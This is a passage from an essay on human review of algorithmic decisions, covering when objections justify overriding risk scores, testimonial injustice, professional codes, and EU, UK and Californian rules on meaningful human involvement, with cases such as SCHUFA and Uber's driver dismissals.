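Let p be the share of scores that are right, w the share of wrongly scored people who object, and r the share of rightly scored people who object. Overriding the algorithm whenever someone objects corrects (1 − p)w of all scores and makes pr of them wrong. This improves accuracy only if (1 − p)w > pr, which means w/r must exceed p/(1 − p).

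If a score is right 80% of the time, an objection alone justifies overriding it only when people with a wrong score are more than four times as likely to object as people with a right one. Above that threshold, more than half of those who object are correct. If the score is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 19 times, so an objection alone is less persuasive when the score is more accurate.

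In a bail hearing, nearly every defendant wants release, so w and r are both close to 1 and the judge learns almost nothing about risk from that wish. The detective who told Trevis Williams that of course he would deny it had a point, because guilty suspects deny things too. But Williams was eight inches taller than the man the victim described, and because few guilty suspects would differ that much from the description, his height was much better evidence than his denial.

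Checking each objection usually works better than accepting or rejecting them all. In the second row of the table, 420 people object, and the score is right about 240 of them, or 57%. If the worker checks each objection and is right 90% of the time, 378 of those decisions will be correct. Adding the 560 correct results that nobody objected to brings overall accuracy to 94%. Checking would help as long as it was right more than 57% of the time, though a worker with a heavy caseload may not have time for it.

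The calculation so far treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The ratio w/r must exceed 8 if wrongly overriding the score does twice as much harm as wrongly following it, but only 2 if wrongly following it does twice as much harm. A screener can therefore reasonably demand more evidence from a parent who disputes a warning about a child than a welfare clerk demands from someone who wants a training course.

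The 80% must also be the system's accuracy on the results people object to, not its overall accuracy. The sepsis model tested in the Boston area classified about 87% of patients correctly, but only one in seven patients it flagged had sepsis.

### When accuracy does not matter

None of this arithmetic applies to a competent adult who refuses treatment. If software that predicts falls perfectly shows that a patient will fall tonight without an alarm, the nurse should tell her so and may try to persuade her to accept one. But if the patient understands and still refuses, the software's accuracy is no argument against her, because she doesn't dispute the prediction and would rather fall than have the alarm.

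A person has authority over what others do to her, but not over everything she might want them to provide. Tammy Dobbs could have refused home care without giving a reason, but a request for 56 hours a week needs a justification that other claimants could accept. A defendant's wish to go home differs from both cases because courts can legally hold people against their will.

Whether a refusal is valid can depend on a disputed fact. When a woman in Spain turns down police protection, officers have to find out whether her partner has threatened her before they know whether the refusal is her own choice. A risk score may help them decide how urgently to ask, but it does not measure whether she is free to answer. Similarly, a high risk of falling is not evidence that a patient who may be delirious cannot understand that risk.

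### Disbelief as a wrong in itself

A worker can also wrong somebody by disbelieving them unfairly, whatever the final decision. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which occurs when a speaker "receives a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer." *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* gives Fricker's example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says yes, but the officer disbelieves him because he is Black.

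Disbelief is sometimes fair. A known liar deserves less credence, and *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* adds that doctors may have good reason to doubt patients whose condition affects their judgement. Pozzi, who applies Fricker's idea to opioid risk scores, agrees that doctors need not believe everything patients tell them.

Pozzi starts from the fact that pain is hard to verify. An X-ray can confirm a broken bone, but a doctor treating chronic pain often has only the patient's word, and so looks for what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one such marker. Pozzi argues that doctors now treat the opioid score in the same way, although they cannot see how it weighs its inputs. Pozzi also objects to using criminal history as an input, because police watch some racial groups more closely than others. If one doctor misjudges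 a patient out of prejudice, colleagues might notice and correct the mistake, but they are less able to do so if they all rely on the same score.

A doctor who trusts a faulty score may have no prejudice about the patient, so the case does not fit Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice neatly. In *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), Pozzi responds to critics who thought automation bias was the real problem. Critics also said the original article idealised ordinary medicine, where doctors disbelieve patients even without software. They had a point, but a biased score can spread one mistake to many doctors.

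A hypothetical case in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* is closer to what Fricker had in mind. A patient asks a psychiatric emergency department for help with suicidal thoughts. Partly because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a model predicts that the need is not urgent, and staff refer the patient elsewhere. Urgent care is sometimes the wrong place for such a patient, but a clinician should determine that through an examination. If the model rates the need as low because earlier staff did not take people with this diagnosis seriously, a worker who follows it passes on that prejudice even if the worker does not share it.

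Nielsen and colleagues found no study that had measured how common testimonial injustice is in medicine, and they think some of the best-known examples have innocent explanations. In one, a woman being stitched after childbirth said it really hurt, and the doctor replied that he was nearly finished. He may have dismissed her pain, or he may have thought that injecting an anaesthetic would hurt more than the last stitch. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) proposes indices for tracking such injustices in algorithmic systems, though anyone using them would still have to judge how much credibility each person deserved.

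Fricker's idea gives workers a strong reason to listen to people and to doubt them only on good grounds, but it does not entitle anyone to the decision they want.

### What professional codes require

Under the American Nurses Association's *2025 ANA Code Of Ethics For Nurses*, nurses should put patients ahead of institutions. If a patient's wishes conflict with those of others and the conflict can't be resolved, the nurse's commitment "remains to the patient." Patients may also refuse treatment without being deceived or coerced. Hiding an alarm under a competent patient's sheet, as one Australian nurse described, would therefore breach the American code. The Canadian Nurses Association's *Guiding Principle 1.2* supports a capable person's right to refuse assessments as well as treatment.

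A nurse can respect a patient's choice without agreeing with it. If the choice seems dangerous, the American code requires the nurse to offer accurate information and, if the danger is immediate, to reduce or remove the risk. The code does not explain how the duty to reduce risk fits with the patient's right to refuse. If an unsteady but competent patient is about to get up alone, the nurse could cite the code to support either stepping in or standing back. The code is easier to interpret when a patient's rights are limited to protect other people, because it allows this only when no less restrictive means would work.

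The code also warns nurses that bonuses or sanctions tied to financial targets can create conflicts of interest, and tells them to disclose conflicts that interfere with care. A nurse at naviHealth who sent a patient's case for possible denial to meet a length-of-stay target would arguably have had to disclose that conflict. Provision 7 tells nurses to question the assumptions behind technology, but not what to do when an alert conflicts with what a patient says or shows. In 2026 a panel convened by the American Nurses Association listed unclear accountability among the risks of AI tools that influence care.

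American social workers have more room to overrule a client. *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, part of the National Association of Social Workers' code, allows them to limit a client's self-determination when the client's actions pose a "serious, foreseeable, and imminent risk" to the client or to others. Allegheny County's tool predicts outcomes over two years, so a high score would hardly show that a danger is imminent, though an allegation might. Under the code, clients' interests come first, but legal duties such as reporting child abuse can override them, and social workers should tell clients so. When they work with families, they should also make clear which members are their clients. A parent reported to a hotline by a stranger may not be a client.

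When an agency's policy conflicts with NASW's code of ethics, NASW tells social workers to seek a resolution consistent with the code's values and to consult others if they cannot find one. Many social workers want more specific help with AI. In a survey of 1,179 American social workers, two thirds said the profession's most pressing need was ethical guidelines, stronger client protections and more training (UT Austin, 2026). Guidelines would be most useful to workers who have some discretion, and Australia's home care assessors have none over funding levels.

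## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Laws on automated decisions mostly bind the employer, while professional codes apply to the individual nurse or social worker. The employer may have to convince a regulator that a person really reviewed the software's output. Most of the systems described so far fall outside the laws below because they are American or Australian. But European, British and Californian rules now define what a reviewer must be able to do, and lawmakers elsewhere could borrow from them.

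### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

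Because of the word "solely", an organisation can have an employee approve every result and claim that Article 22 no longer applies. European regulators have tried to prevent this through guidance, which Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises. Under this guidance, reviewers must actively check the recommendation, consider all the input data, and have the authority and competence to challenge the result, though none of these requirements appear in Article 22 itself.

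The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered another way around the law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the weighting secret and said its clients made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked.

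The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the prohibition applies whether or not the person affected complains.

That finding resembles an agreement rate, and bank staff might have refused most of those applicants anyway. The court didn't require proof of what they would have done without the score. This makes the test much easier for a regulator to apply, though it could catch a bank whose staff think carefully and usually agree with the score. By the same reasoning, the profiles that Polish job centre clerks almost never changed would probably have counted as decisions. But the judgment concerned a score that one company sold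 to another, and it is less clear how far the judgment applies when an organisation runs its own software.

Oddly, Article 22 gives the person affected a right to be heard and to contest the decision only when no human was meaningfully involved. If a bank employee reads the file properly, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to be heard by that employee, although other laws may give her one.

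Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewording it as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed their negotiating position on the package in October 2026.

### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's software looks for signs of fraud by drivers. WageIndicator's *March 2021* says Uber closed four drivers' accounts after two employees on its risk team agreed on each case. In 2021, a court in Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, finding the reviews little more than a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

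Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the two employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that no one at Uber had personal contact with the drivers about the accusation. The court treated the failure to hear the drivers as evidence that the review was not genuine, which partly fills the gap in Article 22.

A second reviewer can help prevent wrongful dismissals. If each reviewer independently notices 30% of false accusations, and either can stop a dismissal, together they will stop 51% of wrongful dismissals (1 − 0.7²). But two people who read the same fraud alert, and do not ask the driver about it, will tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second reviewer will catch no false accusations that the first missed.

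The drivers had sued for information, so winning did not give them their jobs back or establish that they were innocent. The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions, and their general weighting, so that the drivers could challenge the decisions. According to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 another court ordered it to pay that amount.

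### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took full effect in February 2026, organisations can make most kinds of significant decision without a human. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards."

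A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, says that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind the result, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the human was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people without a review.

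Entering the data is not enough either. An Australian home care assessor who interviews somebody for two hours but must accept the algorithm's funding level would fail the British test, however well the interview went. Designing the software does not count, because the designers finish long before anybody applies.

The regulator found that most employers believed their recruitment met this standard, but the evidence suggested that many did not. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who can see every applicant's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review every application, but in practice reads the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator regards these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

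In this example, the manager had authority, training and information, and still did not review the red applications properly. The likely reason is a lack of time, since the regulator was worried about managers who face large numbers of applicants. An organisation cannot show that a human made each decision just by describing its procedure, because two people can apply for the same job on the same day and only one of them may get a human decision.

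If no human was meaningfully involved in a decision, the organisation must explain it, let the person respond, and provide a human review on request. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should consider any new evidence the person supplies, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. As in the EU, people whose cases a human has already reviewed do not get these rights.

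Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) relays the regulator's advice that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. NaviHealth's targets for keeping patients' stays within 1% of a prediction would be hard to reconcile with that advice. The current draft guidance puts more weight on formal authority. The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO in September 2026, plans to publish the final version this winter. A statutory code should follow, but Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest it is likely to take effect.

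### The EU's rules for AI and platform work

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, police forces and benefit offices use to assess people, whether or not the decision is solely automated. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

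Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak remedy, because a developer might satisfy it with a warning in the manual, and professionals who had been warned in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased model as often as a fair one. A stricter rule would require evidence that overseers notice errors.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities. The Act gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of a decision, but Article 14 does not require the overseer to listen to them.

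None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates that law to July 2026. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

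The Platform Work Directive gives people more protection, but it covers only those who work through digital platforms such as Uber, not Amazon's warehouse employees. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their software, and EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that those staff need competence, training, authority and a right to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

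When software makes or supports a decision, workers can ask for an explanation from a contact person with the authority to discuss it. They can also request a review of serious decisions, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Because the right to an explanation covers decisions that software only supported, a platform cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Under the directive, the four Uber drivers would not have had to spend years arguing about whether two employees had really been involved.

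EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). It is too early to know whether platforms will hire enough reviewers or whether the reviewers will change many decisions.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or health care. Businesses that already do this must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement.

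To count as involved, the human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A warehouse manager with the authority to cancel an automatic dismissal might still fail the analysis requirement if they never looked at the employee's reasons.

If no such person is involved, the business generally has to tell people about the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision, and lets them send that reviewer information. Further exceptions cover some decisions about hiring, admissions, work assignments and pay. The rules don't apply to public agencies, so a California county could use a child welfare score without meeting any of these conditions.

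| Rules | Authority and competence | Information | Time | Must someone hear the affected person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidance | In guidance, all input data | Not specified | Yes, after most solely automated decisions |
| AI Act | Yes, with training | The system's limits and how to read its output | "Necessary support" | No, but many can get an explanation |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, with a right to override | Enough to explain the decision | Enough staff | Yes, on request |
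| UK law and draft guidance | In guidance | In guidance, the data behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect | Yes, after solely automated decisions |
| California | Yes | The output and other relevant information | Not specified | On appeal, where the business offers one |

No law in the table sets a minimum time per case. A reviewer with 200 files and a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which may be enough to check a date of birth but not to phone anyone. Judges in American bail hearings spend two to five minutes on each case, so lawmakers may be reluctant to set a minimum that the courts would not meet. A regulator could still ask an employer to show that its reviewers have time to do what the rules require.

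### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies like these in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made without a human, some required that humans keep discretion, and others tried to make human involvement "meaningful." He argues that all of them rely on people to tell good advice from bad and correct the bad, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably.

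Green also claims that human oversight does harm by making dubious systems easier to adopt. An agency that wants to use an inaccurate or unfair tool can answer critics by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The debate then moves from whether to use the tool to how staff should use it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

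Australia's home care system partly supports the second claim. Its health department told critics that assessors still exercised judgement, although the Ombudsman found that assessors had no legal power to replace a result. But the critics were not reassured, and they eventually got an official investigation. The promise of human judgement gave them a standard to hold the government to, and Green's argument tends to leave out this effect.

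Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public, or its representatives, should then be able to review and reject that case before the agency adopts the tool. He does not want to remove the humans and leave the algorithms running. His proposal would be slow and expensive, and politicians could still approve a bad tool, but it would put the burden of proof on the organisation that says its reviewers will catch mistakes.

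### The moral crumple zone

Those reviewers may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human in an automated system can instead protect the reputation of the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a failure. The person blamed is often the one closest to the accident, who may have had little control over it.

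One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel misled operators into thinking the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling, a serious mistake that made the accident much worse. Elish argues that public accounts of such accidents concentrate on the operator and neglect the design.

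Elish's idea of a crumple zone fits frontline workers only partly. Kentucky's judges seem to have followed lenient recommendations because doing so protected them from blame, the opposite of what Elish describes. But workers who follow a faulty system can become a crumple zone when their employer can say the decision was theirs. An Australian official, for example, might say this of an assessor who entered the answers.

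Requiring a human reviewer by law could therefore make things worse for the worker without helping the affected person. If the law names the reviewer as responsible but leaves the caseload and targets unchanged, the reviewer's safest response is to follow the output and write a careful note. The Platform Work Directive's protection from dismissal is meant to prevent this, but it would not stop an employer from giving the reviewer too many cases.

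### Evidence that reviewers can catch errors

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that reviewers never help. Allegheny County's screeners partly made up for scores that were mistakenly low, and Adam Hart saw that a sepsis protocol was wrong for his patient. Both had information besides the software's output. Green's evidence comes partly from experiments in which people had little information beyond what the tool used, so it probably understates what a well-informed reviewer can do. The results for bail judges, however, support Green's claim.

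An organisation can test how good its own reviewers are. It could take 200 closed cases in which independent experts agree on the right answer, attach a wrong algorithmic output to half and a right one to the rest, and have staff decide them as they would live cases. Because the cases are closed, nobody is harmed if a reviewer accepts a planted error.

The test has to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Suppose reviewers change 60 of the 100 wrong outputs in the test, but also 10 of the 100 correct ones. If the real system is right 90% of the time, it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 live cases. The reviewers would correct 60 of them and introduce 90 new ones, leaving 130 mistakes. If they wrongly changed only 5% of the correct outputs, there would be 85 mistakes, and the review would be worth having. It could also be worth having at the 10% rate if the mistakes they correct are much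 more harmful than the ones they introduce.

Employers can use the same test to compare designs, for example by having some staff decide before they see the output, or by removing the need for a supervisor's approval. Staff who know they are being tested will take more care than usual, so poor results would be more conclusive than good ones, which show only what reviewers can do when they are being careful.

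The test also works only for disputes that have a right answer. It cannot show whether a nurse should respect a patient's refusal of an alarm, though it could show whether nurses notice the refusal.

Green could accept most of this, because he also wants evidence before an agency relies on human oversight. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen before that evidence exists. The laws above let organisations say their reviewers are competent and leave regulators to disprove it later, usually after somebody complains. Green would stop an organisation from using the system until it had shown that the oversight worked. His approach seems right for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing a child from their family, but harder to justify for a tool that recommends which benefit form to send.

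### The records a regulator would need

Organisations usually prove that oversight exists with a written procedure, a training certificate and a name on each file. Uber could have produced at least the first and the last. To check whether the reviewers make a difference, a regulator would need records of individual decisions:

- the output as the reviewer saw it, with the time, the version of the software and any default or warning that came with it
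- what the reviewer would have decided without the output, in at least a random sample of cases
- what the affected person said or asked for, in their own words, and whether it reached the reviewer before the decision
- the final decision and the reason for it
- every change to the inputs after the first result, with the old answer, the new one and the evidence for the change
- requests to override the output, including those that a supervisor refused
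- the time spent on each case, the reviewer's caseload, and any targets or discipline connected with overrides
- the outcome of each complaint and appeal, including those that people withdrew, and an independent check of some cases in which nobody appealed

Suppose an office has these records for 120 disputes, and the final decision matched the system's original output in 84 of them, or 70%. If the reviewers had reached the same answer on their own in 60 of those 84, they deferred to the software in at most 24. For the 60, a regulator worried about fairness should look at how the reviewers treat people. If 16 of the 36 people who won their disputes did so because a reviewer altered the inputs, the official count would show only 20 overrides, and the regulator should ask why staff felt unable to disagree openly.

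Existing laws require only parts of this. The AI Act will oblige organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs need not include what the affected person said. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks for a record of the human's part in each decision and suggests monitoring the results of reviews that people request. It warns that the system may be faulty if reviewers often change decisions. It is harder to interpret reviewers never changing a decision, because the system may be excellent or they may not be reading the files.

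The records carry risks of their own. Managers could use a log of how long a caseworker spends on each file to set another productivity target, and French regulators and judges have already disagreed about how closely Amazon may time its employees. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring employers to keep the timings away from line managers and delete them after an audit. The people affected might also not want an agency to store everything they say about their health or their marriage.

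The entry about the person's objection is the most likely to be wrong, because an official usually writes it. Sending people a copy to correct would help. So would phoning a random sample of those with no recorded objection to ask whether they had raised one. Some will have objected to a worker who never wrote it down, and others will not have known there was a score to object to.
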